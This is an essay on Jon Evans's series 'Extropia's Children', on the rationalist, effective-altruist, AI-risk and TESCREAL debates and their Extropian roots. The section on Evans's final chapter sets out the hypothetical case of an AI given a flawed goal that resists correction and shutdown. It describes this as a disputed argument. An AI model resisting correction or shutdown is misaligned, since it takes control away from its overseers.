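# Jon Evans's "Extropia's Children": a history of the rationalist movement from the Extropians onward

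## Jon Evans, his series and the groups it describes

"Extropia's Children" is a seven-chapter history that Jon Evans, a Canadian novelist and software engineer, published in 2022 in his email newsletter, Gradient Ascendant. It covers movements that came to prominence after 2000: the rationalists, effective altruism, the people who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, Bitcoin, and a few small groups that Evans regards as cults. Evans claims that all of them lead back to one 1990s mailing list, where technological optimists called the Extropians argued about the future. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, he writes that a "teenage supergenius" joined the list, and that this "odd seed led, via Harry Potter," to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and the birth of Bitcoin.

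The teenager is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded an AI research institute and started the rationalists' main website. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction that brought many new readers to the website from 2010 onward.

Pablo Stafforini, a researcher active in effective altruism, keeps an online bibliography that includes the series and a later summary post. The entry for the post has an AI-generated abstract that traces "cryptocurrencies" and "modern AI philosophy" as a whole to the mailing list. Evans makes the narrower claim that Bitcoin and the movement concerned with AI risk originated there. He was not alone in treating these groups as a family. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres soon put most of them under a single acronym, TESCREAL, for a much more hostile purpose.

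### Evans's career

Evans comes from near Toronto and studied electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo, then switched from hardware to software. He spent his twenties alternating between engineering jobs and travel, and made his name as a writer with thrillers set in the developing world. The first, *Dark Places*, won a Canadian prize for best first novel. He was also a columnist for TechCrunch, a technology industry news site. He wrote about 500 articles there, according to *About Jon*, the longer biography on his website, and wrote weekly for a decade, according to the shorter one, *About The Author*. During the same years he was chief technology officer of HappyFunCorp, a software consultancy.

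In 2019 he became director of the GitHub Archive Program. GitHub is the site where most programmers store and share their code, and the programme put the world's open-source software on microfilm in a vault under an Arctic mountain in Svalbard, to keep it readable for a thousand years. By the time he wrote "Extropia's Children", Evans had watched Silicon Valley for a long time and knew how to tell a story. He had no academic post, and no editor oversaw the newsletter.

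Evans was an engineer at Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast the answers to questions such as who will win the World Cup or whether machines will kill everyone, by September 2023. Neither biography includes a starting date, so he may or may not have held the job while he was writing the chapters. The timing has some bearing on how much of an outsider he was, since this kind of forecasting is a favourite pursuit of the people he was writing about.

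After the series, Evans co-founded Dispatch AI, which used language models to analyse software projects. He then joined former Metaculus colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that applies AI to research problems, and later went to Meta Superintelligence Labs as a "solutions architect". He has since left Meta, according to Reletter's *Gradient Ascendant*, a newsletter directory listing that includes the job among his previous ones. Evans was therefore not working for a leading AI developer when he wrote about the fear of AI. He was already familiar with the subject, however. His 2009 novel *Swarm* is about networks of neural nets, and in the 2010s he began helping to review applications for AIGrant, a funding scheme for AI projects.

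### His outlook in 2023

The best record of what Evans thought about AI is *Doomed to discuss AI*, an episode of Changelog & Friends, a podcast for software developers. He recorded it in early September 2023, as his novel *Exadelic* went on sale. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, so the attributions here are inferred from context.

One of the hosts invited Evans to talk about his "cultural history of AI doom", mentioning the 1990s mailing lists. Evans began nearly two centuries earlier, with *Frankenstein*. He pointed out that Mary Shelley's creature teaches itself to read and speak, and that the other characters worry it will reproduce and take over the world. He counted the creature as an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The conversation then moved to ultrasound and the pyramids and never really returned to the Extropians.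 Evans did mention Yudkowsky, calling him "the high priest" of the view that people must stop building AI. He recalled Yudkowsky saying on Twitter that a story by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had settled what he would do with his life.

Evans called himself a "radical moderate". He believed neither that AI would kill everyone nor that it would turn everyone "into angels". He thought that talk of future super-intelligences was talk about new gods, and that the argument over them was as much religious as anything else.

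The hosts also asked Evans to place himself on a scale from zero, meaning no doom, to 100, meaning utter doom, with Yudkowsky at the top. He answered that if he had to use it, he would be "like 30 on the doom" in the long term, but he was "really quite unconcerned" about the short and medium term. Quoting this as a 30 per cent chance of human extinction would be a mistake, because nobody had yet defined doom when he answered. When the three of them tried to define it a minute later, their suggestions ranged from *Terminator 2* to a planet converted into computer hardware. Evans also distrusted the scale because he expected a future so strange that people would look back and find they had been asking the wrong question.

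Another of his remarks has aged badly. When one host, Jerod Santo, said that AI seemed to have reached a plateau, Evans agreed entirely. He recalled that people at San Francisco AI events the previous winter had been dazed because something new came out every week, but said things had "pretty much plateaued" since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He thought everyone in the field would say the same. He therefore thought that the signatories of the March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models, had "made a bad call".

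Evans held that view in 2023, and it is now out of date. His own newsletter shows how much has changed. In 2026 he was explaining to readers how to run an always-on AI agent that can deploy code, and writing in the past tense about the decades when software engineers "were the elect". His case against the letter relied on the plateau, so it is now weaker. "Extropia's Children", which he published the year before the interview, does not depend on the plateau.

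### How the series appeared

Gradient Ascendant is a free Substack newsletter that Evans started in 2022 to write about AI research, its prospects and its "weirdness". The seven chapters were among its early issues. They run from "The Wunderkind", on the young Yudkowsky, to "The Inferno of the Nerds", on whether AI really threatens human survival. On 5 June 2023 Evans collected the series in one post, *Extropia's Children Redux*, which links to each chapter and its update.

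Stafforini's bibliography dates *Extropia's Children, Chapter 3*, *Chapter 6* and *Chapter 7* to 2022, but *Chapter 4*, on effective altruism, and *Chapter 5*, on Yudkowsky's pessimism, to 2025. The 2025 date cannot be right, because Evans linked to all seven chapters in June 2023. If he published them in order, as the numbering suggests, chapters 4 and 5 also date from 2022.

The contents are also a reason to date the whole series to 2022, and the 2025 in the bibliography is probably a cataloguing error. The title of Chapter 4, "What You Owe The Future", looks like a play on *What We Owe the Future*, which the philosopher William MacAskill published in August 2022. The updates also cover the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors.

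A fair reading of Evans takes into account the time between his chapters and their updates. He wrote the original text on effective altruism when the movement was, in his words, "increasingly controversial", and updated it after the scandal that most damaged the movement's reputation.

### The groups

**The Extropians** came first. Max More, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, and a friend who went by T.O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988, printing 50 copies. A mailing list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. These dates come from *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), who had exchanged ideas with several of the people involved.

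The Extropians' name comes from "extropy", a play on the physics term "entropy". Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it tends to rise in a system closed off from its surroundings. Extropy is the opposite tendency, towards more order, intelligence and life. It has no units and nobody can measure it, and Goertzel calls it a philosophical term rather than a scientific one. The group's website presented it as a metaphor for the "attitudes and values shared by those who want to overcome human limits" through technology.

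That ambition makes the Extropians a branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to get past biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Their politics set them apart from other transhumanists. Extropian doctrine held that there could be no socialist Extropians, and most of them wanted to abolish government or come close to it, which is why Goertzel suggests "libertarian transhumanism" as a short description.

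They differed a good deal on other matters. Extending life mattered most to More, who was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines that would leave humans behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and told an interviewer that people's fate was largely irrelevant. But More imagined a superior being who would "exude benevolence". Goertzel saw this contradiction as both the movement's main weakness and a source of its energy. He wrote his essay within months of the suicide of Sasha Chislenko, a close friend in the movement, and much of it is about Chislenko. The essay is a better guide to dates and doctrines than to what Extropians in general were like.

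Accounts of who belonged to the Extropians tend not to distinguish between posting to a mailing list, helping to run an organisation and being a hero to its members. Goertzel names Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023), also lists Minsky, Drexler and Yudkowsky, and adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and three men he considers the likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor.

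**SL4** was a mailing list about the Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. Yudkowsky started it around 2000, after his years on the Extropians list. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised to rate how startling ideas about the future are. In September 2000, Goertzel referred to a "Singularitarian" list of Yudkowsky's, which may have been a forerunner of SL4 or an early description of it.

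**MIRI**, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Goertzel traces it to discussions on the "Singularitarian" list. Although Yudkowsky is now known for predicting disaster, the institute's first purpose was to bring about "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could make itself steadily smarter by rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky reasoned that such a machine could then work out nanotechnology, life extension and the other puzzles on the Extropians' list. The institute later turned to how to stop such a machine from doing harm, and took its present name in 2013.

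**LessWrong** is the website around which the rationalists formed. Yudkowsky launched it in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he had been writing alongside Hanson. Its founding texts are the Sequences, his long run of essays on how to reason well, with much about probability and the errors human minds are prone to. *Rat Traps*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to the movement, describes the site as the rationalists' "de facto common room", where they wrote small treatises on decision theory and competed to explain a theorem most clearly.

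**The Center for Applied Rationality**, founded in 2012, grew out of discussions on LessWrong. It develops ways of teaching people to reason better and runs in-person retreats where they can practise.

**Effective altruism** is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It has no single founding date. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar, began in New York in 2007. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, began in Oxford in 2009, and people in the Oxford circle settled on the name "effective altruism" in 2011. The movement focused on global poverty at first. Many members later took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and turned to the risk from AI as part of it.

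That shift brought effective altruists into a field where Yudkowsky's institute had been working for years. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant in the Berkeley rationalist scene remembers first hearing about effective altruism after the Singularity Institute had become MIRI. It seemed "cool" but not really for them, and then "EA started to eat AI safety".

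## Evans's account, from one mailing list to several movements

Evans tells the history of these groups largely through Yudkowsky, who is the "wunderkind" of the first chapter and reappears in the fifth as a man who has given up hope for humanity. Most of the other chapters each follow a movement that Evans connects to Yudkowsky or to the Extropians. Evans states each chapter's subject in its subtitle, often as a question that he leaves open. The outline below is based on those subtitles, so it is more reliable about what Evans set out to explain than about how he explained it.

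A common origin on a small mailing list would explain the overlap between three seemingly unrelated groups: people who expect AI to kill everyone, people who give a tenth of their salary to charity, and people who want to bring back kings. Many of them have read the same websites, and some have known each other for years.

### Yudkowsky's path

In the subtitle of Chapter 1, Evans goes from a teenager joining a mailing list to several movements in two sentences, mentioning only Harry Potter in between. The subtitle omits the intermediate steps, which were SL4, the Singularity Institute, the essays and LessWrong. Different things were passed on at each step.

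Yudkowsky got a subject and an audience from the Extropians. Members of their mailing list were arguing about AI and human extinction by 1996, when he was still in his teens. He took their most ambitious goal, a machine smarter than any person, and made it the purpose of a new mailing list and then of an institute.

LessWrong spread habits of argument more than Extropian doctrine. The site put rationality first, partly to reach people who would have been put off by talk of an AI apocalypse. Readers could learn to think in probabilities and look for their own biases, and begin to fear AI later or not at all. This makes the movement's descent from the Extropians harder to trace, because plenty of rationalists had no reason to know the group had existed.

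The Harry Potter story brought people in. Its hero, who grew up with a scientist stepfather, investigates magic by forming and testing hypotheses. Readers who enjoyed the story could go on to the essays, which teach the same methods.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had become a pessimist. On 1 April 2022 he wrote that survival was "unattainable" and that people should help humanity to die with slightly more dignity. His institute had not worked out how to make a superintelligent machine safe, and he expected everyone else's research to fail too. He thought work on seeing inside neural networks would at best let somebody at Google's AI lab DeepMind give a highly speculative warning. Because he posted this on April Fools' Day, there was some doubt about how literally he meant it, which may be why Evans writes in the subtitle of Chapter 5 only that Yudkowsky "seems to think" it is too late.

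Evans called that chapter "Irrationalism", which suggests he disagreed. But Yudkowsky's despair has a lot in common with his early optimism. He wanted to build a superintelligence when he was young and later came to dread one, because he had changed his mind about whether it would turn out well. At both times he believed that such a machine was coming and that it would settle everything.

Evans seems to have read the original messages for this part of the story. CinnasVerses, an anonymous poster on a forum hostile to the rationalists, dismisses him as "already an AI cultist" but calls him the only person they know of who has read Yudkowsky's early posts. The poster also quotes Yudkowsky, at 23, describing his own motives as almost entirely altruistic. If the quotation is accurate, he described himself this way several years before effective altruism had a name.

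### The cults

Evans promises "bizarre cults" in the subtitle of Chapter 1. Chapters 3 to 7 cover other subjects, so he probably discusses the cults in Chapter 2.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan's 2025 article in Asterisk, discusses three groups. Leverage Research was an organisation that experimented with psychological techniques on its own staff. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. The Zizians were followers of a blogger known as Ziz, and American authorities have linked them to several killings. Brennan wrote three years after Evans, so these groups are examples of the kind Evans had in mind and may not be the ones he covered.

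Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been involved with such groups, including former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These close ties got people to talk, but they may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community, which Brennan describes as "remarkably functional".

These groups are also far removed from the Extropians. Their members generally came from the rationalist scene around LessWrong, and could have joined without ever hearing of the 1990s list. To call the groups Extropia's children, Evans has to show that something from the list survived in the rationalist community and then helped to produce them, not only that their members were rationalists.

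### Bitcoin

In chapter 3, "Extropicoin Extrapolated", Evans points out that many 1990s cypherpunks were also Extropians. The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who wanted to use cryptography to protect people from governments and companies. Some of them hoped to create digital money that no bank or state could control, which appealed to Extropians who wanted little or no government.

Evans adds, as a riddle, that the person most closely connected with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unknown inventor, is no longer alive and yet, some would argue, not dead. He must mean Hal Finney, the programmer who received the first Bitcoin transaction. In *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco reprints an article he wrote in October 2014, two months after Alcor froze Finney's body. Prisco asks readers not to say that Finney "passed away", because cryonics enthusiasts expect future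 science to revive people like him. He also recalls that cryonics was a frequent topic on the Extropians' list.

Prisco, writing as an admirer, connected the Extropians to Bitcoin eight years before Evans did, in a 2014 article called "The Extropian Roots of Bitcoin".

The evidence includes borrowed ideas as well as shared members. Wei Dai, who also took part in the Extropians' discussions, proposed a digital currency called b-money in 1998, and Nakamoto cited it in the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin. But Dai and Finney were also cypherpunks, so the same evidence would fit a history in which Bitcoin came from the cypherpunks, some of whom happened to join the Extropians' discussions.

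Bitcoin did not come through Yudkowsky, whichever list deserves the credit. It was running by January 2009, and he only began publishing his Harry Potter story in 2010. In the subtitle of Chapter 1, Evans includes Bitcoin among the things the teenager's arrival led to "via Harry Potter", which these dates rule out. Chapter 3 gives a better account, in which Bitcoin and the rationalists at most share an origin.

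### Effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

In Chapter 4, Evans asks whether the purpose of effective altruism is to do as much good as possible with the money available or to protect "trillions of future humans" from an AI apocalypse. He notes that some members answer "both".

That answer is less evasive than it sounds, because the two aims can coincide. Suppose that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would save ten million lives on average, far more than the same money could save if spent on malaria nets. Anyone who accepts these figures and counts future people equally with those alive now will conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe is the most efficient way to help people.

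Researchers can run trials to measure how many deaths malaria nets prevent, but no trial can show whether a grant to an AI institute has cut the risk of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, or has raised it. The number of future people is so large that almost any guess at the reduction in risk produces an enormous estimated benefit. Some critics also reject the premise that failing to bring people into existence is a loss comparable to letting living people die.

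The question matters to Evans's history because the two aims have different origins. The Extropians had little influence on the aim of giving efficiently to the poor, but effective altruists who want to protect the distant future from superintelligence share their main concern with Yudkowsky's institute and, through him, with the Extropians' mailing list. Evans's account therefore fits effective altruists better the more weight they put on AI.

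By June 2023, Evans had updated the history with new information on some of the main characters and on how FTX's collapse had affected effective altruism. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, linked two of the branches Evans describes, since he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and gave to causes that included work on AI risk.

David Z. Morris, in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, describes how Bankman-Fried came to the movement. He had grown up with utilitarianism, largely through long conversations with his mother. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Then he met MacAskill, who introduced him to "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. By mid-2022 he had given $36.5 million to organisations that worked to build up effective altruism itself. Morris adds that much of the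 money was stolen, and that MacAskill led several of the organisations that received it.

FTX shows how much money depended on these ideas by 2022, and it was an obvious addition for Evans to make. But it is weak evidence of descent from the Extropians. Bankman-Fried got his principles from moral philosophy, first at home and then from an Oxford philosopher, not from a 1990s mailing list. The updates also came out several months before a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, so they could not include what emerged at the trial.

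### Neoreaction

The title of Chapter 6, "Geeks for Monarchy Redux", refers to Klint Finley's *Geeks for Monarchy* (2013), an article on TechCrunch, where Evans was a columnist. Finley described a community of bloggers who wanted to turn the clock back to before the French Revolution. These neoreactionaries reject democracy and favour rule by a monarch or a chief executive. *The American Conservative* and *The Week* soon covered the subject too.

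Evans asks how a website built for rational thinking came to attract "a tiny but thriving coterie" of far-right racists who hoped to replace democracy with monarchy. He is harsh about these neoreactionaries but fairly careful about LessWrong. He calls their group tiny. He also writes that the site attracted them, so they may have formed their opinions elsewhere and come for the conversation. Neoreaction is therefore a different sort of branch from the AI risk movement, whose central ideas Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked out themselves.

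### Which AI risks deserve worry

In the last chapter, "The Inferno of the Nerds", Evans considers whether the fear at the centre of the story is justified. He asks whether "our meddling" with AI could accidentally produce a superintelligence that destroys everyone, or whether other risks from AI deserve more worry. The title is a twist on "the rapture of the nerds", an old joke about people who look forward to the Singularity as Christians look forward to being taken up to heaven.

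In the usual version of the argument, engineers build a hostile machine by accident. They give a system a goal that doesn't quite capture what they want, and the system becomes capable enough to pursue it against their wishes. It then resists correction, because being switched off or altered would stop it from reaching the goal. Every step is open to dispute. A critic may doubt that a machine would become so capable so quickly, that it would hold to one goal so rigidly, or that its makers would fail to notice in time.

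Evans's language suggests he had doubts. He calls the danger "fabled" and the machine "godlike", and he used similar language on the podcast the following year. His podcast answers may not reflect what he thought when he wrote the chapter, before GPT-4 came out, but he is plainly sceptical of Yudkowsky's certainty in both.

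## Two other accounts: the TESCREAL thesis and the rationalists' own histories

Gebru and Torres trace the same family of movements back past the Extropians' mailing list to twentieth-century eugenics. They also blame these movements for the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Rationalists' own histories are mostly about psychology and philosophy, and effective altruists usually begin theirs with charity.

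### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru runs DAIR, a research institute that studies the harms of AI. Torres took part in the movement for about a decade before deciding that it was dangerous. They had been using the acronym for about a year when the online journal First Monday published their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", in April 2024. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, they coined it in 2023. Torres explained it to a general audience in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* on 15 June 2023, noting that the word had been appearing for a few months.

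The acronym therefore appeared after Evans's chapters, so he can't have got the idea for the series from it. It appeared at about the same time as his updates, which he collected on 5 June. But Torres had been attacking longtermism since at least 2021, before the acronym existed.

Most of the seven ideologies have come up already, but cosmism is unfamiliar. Goertzel set it out in a 2010 manifesto, where he expected people to merge with machines and some to live entirely as software. Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, the "backbone" of the bundle.

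The overlap between the groups is the easiest part of the thesis to document. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote papers that longtermists treat as founding texts. Yudkowsky, who went from the Extropians to LessWrong, also links several of the groups. Globaia's simplified guide to the paper lists MIRI under three of the seven headings. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has funded the rationalists and was an early investor in DeepMind.

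Gebru and Torres argue that the groups share beliefs as well as members, above all the belief that technology will bring either paradise or extinction. Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^58 digital people illustrates how one ideology can depend on another. A longtermist who relies on that figure has to accept the transhumanist idea that a mind can run on a computer, though one who counts only the people who might live on Earth over the next billion years does not have to.

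Torres is less careful about who belongs. Near the start of the Truthdig article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and thinks future generations matter a great deal is linked to two of them, even if she has never thought about uploading her mind. Torres names Musk, Altman and MacAskill as examples, and it is much easier to show that they meet the second definition than the first.

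**Descent from eugenics** is the most serious charge. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). The first began with Francis Galton, in the decades after Darwin, and declined in the 1970s. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Supporters of the second wave say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and their main example is the TESCREAL bundle.

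They cite several kinds of evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom sent the list an email claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. When Torres found it years later, Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur but, according to Torres, didn't withdraw the claim. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have too many children. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scheme for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

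Huxley connects the word directly to the eugenics movement, but he doesn't show where More's group got its values thirty years later. The emails are strong evidence of racism among prominent Extropians, whether or not they had read Huxley. The scoring scheme is weak evidence of intellectual ancestry, because plenty of universities and employers rank people by test scores without having learned it from transhumanists. Gebru and Torres also worked mainly from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. These sources can establish what Bostrom wrote, but not that such attitudes are "pervasive" among ordinary members, as Gebru and Torres claim.

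They think the ideology does its damage through **the race to AGI**. Torres made this argument to the writer R.U. Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine in the late 2000s, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (2023). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had attended many transhumanist conferences. His co-founder Shane Legg had received $100,000 from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch and had spoken at its summits. Torres accepts that profit is the other half of the explanation, and doesn't claim that the ideology explains AI in general.

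This argument is strongest for DeepMind's early years, when anyone hoping to get rich had safer options than AGI. It is weaker for companies that joined once there were billions of dollars to be made, since profit would be enough to explain why they did. Sirius doubted that most owners and programmers in Silicon Valley cared about trillions of future people. Torres agreed that many of them wouldn't use the word "transhumanism", but had a "strong suspicion" that they shared the outlook.

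Gebru and Torres also make an argument about engineering that doesn't depend on their historical claims about eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a particular purpose, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no particular purpose, so "one cannot design appropriate tests" for it. They want researchers to build systems with a defined use.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts the TESCREAL thesis's account of the field's roots and adds that the promised utopia leaves out Black and marginalised people.

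### How the thesis differs from Evans's history

Torres put the letters of "TESCREAL" in roughly the order in which the movements appeared, starting in the late 1980s. The first Extropians date from the same time, so from then on Torres and Evans cover the same decades. But Gebru and Torres also trace the movements back to eugenics. They think the Extropians passed on something old and discredited, while Evans thinks the Extropians started something new.

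Evans follows people who knew or read one another, so he includes Bitcoin, neoreaction and the cults, none of which has a letter in the TESCREAL acronym. Because Gebru and Torres follow ideologies, they give cosmism a letter although it never had much of a following of its own. Readers don't always distinguish the ideologies from communities. For example, *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, explains the acronym as a name for "distinct but overlapping communities".

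They also disagree about what the later groups inherited. Evans thinks it was largely contacts, interests and a way of arguing. Gebru and Torres think it was a set of values, especially the habit of measuring people by their intelligence. Evidence that members of the later groups had little contact with former Extropians would count against Evans's claim, but not against Gebru and Torres's. Evidence that effective altruists arrived at their values by some other route, such as utilitarian philosophy, would count against Gebru and Torres.

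Torres wants the bundle "named, called out and criticized", and writes as a former member with a duty to warn people. Evans also criticizes some of his subjects harshly, but he was telling a story about people, and he left several of its main questions open. The two are most alike when they compare the movement's ideas to religion. Evans compared talk of superintelligence to talk of new gods, and Torres describes transhumanism as a religion that atheists invented, with its own heaven and version of resurrection.

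### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about the acronym is that it groups people who can't stand each other's views. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is causing deaths. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan partly defends grouping them. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believed in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs held by everyone in it. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

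Sirius raised much the same point with Torres. He knew Goertzel as a humanist who wanted to help everyone alive now, and said most people he met in the main transhumanist organisation around 2007 considered themselves liberals. "I recognize and affirm that," Torres replied, explaining that the term was meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects" of it, because those had become the most influential. Torres gave the example of James Hughes, a democratic socialist and transhumanist whose influence was minor compared with Bostrom's.

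This is a reasonable defence of criticising Bostrom, but also a large concession, because a label for the worst and most powerful strand of several movements can't also describe the movements as a whole. The Truthdig article, published a few months earlier, presents the bundle as a single worldview behind the whole debate about AI.

Hughes has gone further than Brennan. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote an essay that treats the attack on TESCREAL as a conspiracy theory, in which a Silicon Valley elite promotes a toxic bundle of ideas. They want the political left to have its own futurism, and they were still making the case in the 2025 Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* But the charge of conspiracy doesn't fit Gebru and Torres's paper very well. They accept that many people who work on AGI are unaware of any connection to these ideologies,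 but say the ideologies drive the AGI race anyway, which requires influence and money but not a secret plan.

The charge that the TESCREAL thesis relies on guilt by association is fairer. Bostrom's email is evidence about Bostrom and the list he sent it to, but it is weak evidence about people who joined effective altruism twenty years later to buy malaria nets. Torres answers that the most radical views often come from the most influential figures. That makes the leaders' views relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust the institutions they run, but it doesn't show that their followers are eugenicists.

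Brennan and Torres also disagree about whether any of this is dangerous. Torres worries that people who expect trillions of future lives will sacrifice the living for them. Brennan replies that moral philosophers have always argued over repellent thought experiments, and that longtermists generally treat the idea of killing people for a tiny reduction in risk as a paradox to solve. The large funders still pay for work that helps people now. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over facts, since anyone who believed climate change was the most likely cause of extinction could use longtermism to justify banning aeroplanes.

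Torres can cite at least one case of people taking the ideas to an extreme. Bankman-Fried's brother and another person at FTX discussed buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a disaster that killed up to 99.9 per cent of humanity. They never bought the island, and the discussion is evidence only of how two people at FTX talked.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to the critics and traces their talk of apocalyptic religion to early and mid-twentieth-century theological debates. Even if that history is right, it doesn't make Gebru and Torres wrong about AI, just as a eugenicist intellectual ancestor wouldn't make effective altruists wrong about malaria or extinction. Such an ancestor would be a reason to check whether effective altruists had kept any of his assumptions.

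### The rationalists' own histories

Rationalists usually begin their own histories with the study of cognitive biases. When Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences in the late 2000s, psychologists were reporting that trivial things could steer people's behaviour. In one famous experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida". A reader of the Sequences could hope to resist such effects by learning about them. Then other researchers repeated many of the experiments and failed to get the same results. By 2014, people who had attended the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops were saying that the main benefit was the social life.

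The rationalists treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person expects something, so "a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war this century" makes sense even though nobody can rerun the century to count the wars. This habit made it natural to estimate the probability of human extinction. It came from statistics and philosophy, which have no particular connection to the Extropians.

Rationalists correctly say that their movement started on the blog Overcoming Bias. But Yudkowsky and Hanson, who both wrote for it, had been on the Extropians' mailing list, so a history that begins with the blog just starts the story later than Evans does.

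Some older members trace the movement much further back, to science fiction, analytic philosophy, Zen Buddhism and General Semantics. General Semantics was Alfred Korzybski's 1930s programme for training people not to confuse words with the things they stand for. Yudkowsky has endorsed this history on the whole, but he rejects the theory of meaning it attributes to him. The history also counts Charles Peirce as a forerunner, because in 1878 he explained the meaning of a claim by its observable consequences. But these members think Yudkowsky worked out something similar the hard way, without having properly absorbed Peirce, which would make Peirce a predecessor rather than an influence.

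These histories explain the rationalists' methods better than they explain why so many rationalists think about AI. Yudkowsky's early reading is more useful for explaining the interest in AI. He has credited two books with making him a transhumanist: Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, on nanotechnology, and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, on scientists with extravagant plans for the future. The rationalists may well have got their methods from psychology and philosophy and their main cause from the Extropians' world.

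### Where effective altruism came from

The usual history of effective altruism doesn't include the Extropians. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries have a duty to help distant strangers, and a later generation looked for the charities that would help them most effectively. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a collection of essays critical of the movement, starts with GiveWell and Giving What We Can, and their focus on people alive today. Against Professional Philosophy's *Defective Altruism* (2022) quotes the movement's own website, which credits "scholars at Oxford University" with formalising the movement. In this account, longtermism came later, as some members reasoned their way to unexpected conclusions and technology billionaires began to fund it.

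Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) argues that this gets the order wrong. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online and analysed 4,836 documents, most of them from 2006 to 2022. She concluded that AI and extinction had been central from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight". In her account, the movement's leaders talked to the public about global poverty and to each other about a transhumanist agenda that came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, using phrases like "doing good" that were vague enough to cover both.

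Her best evidence concerns the founders. Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped create. Jason Matheny, who introduced Ord to the health statistics that let donors compare charities, was arguing by 2006 that reducing the risk of extinction was the cheapest way to save lives. Stafforini, whose bibliography lists Evans's series, founded the Argentine chapter of Bostrom's transhumanist association in 2003. The style of argument also has a precedent, since the Singularity Institute was using cost-effectiveness calculations to appeal for donations in 2002.

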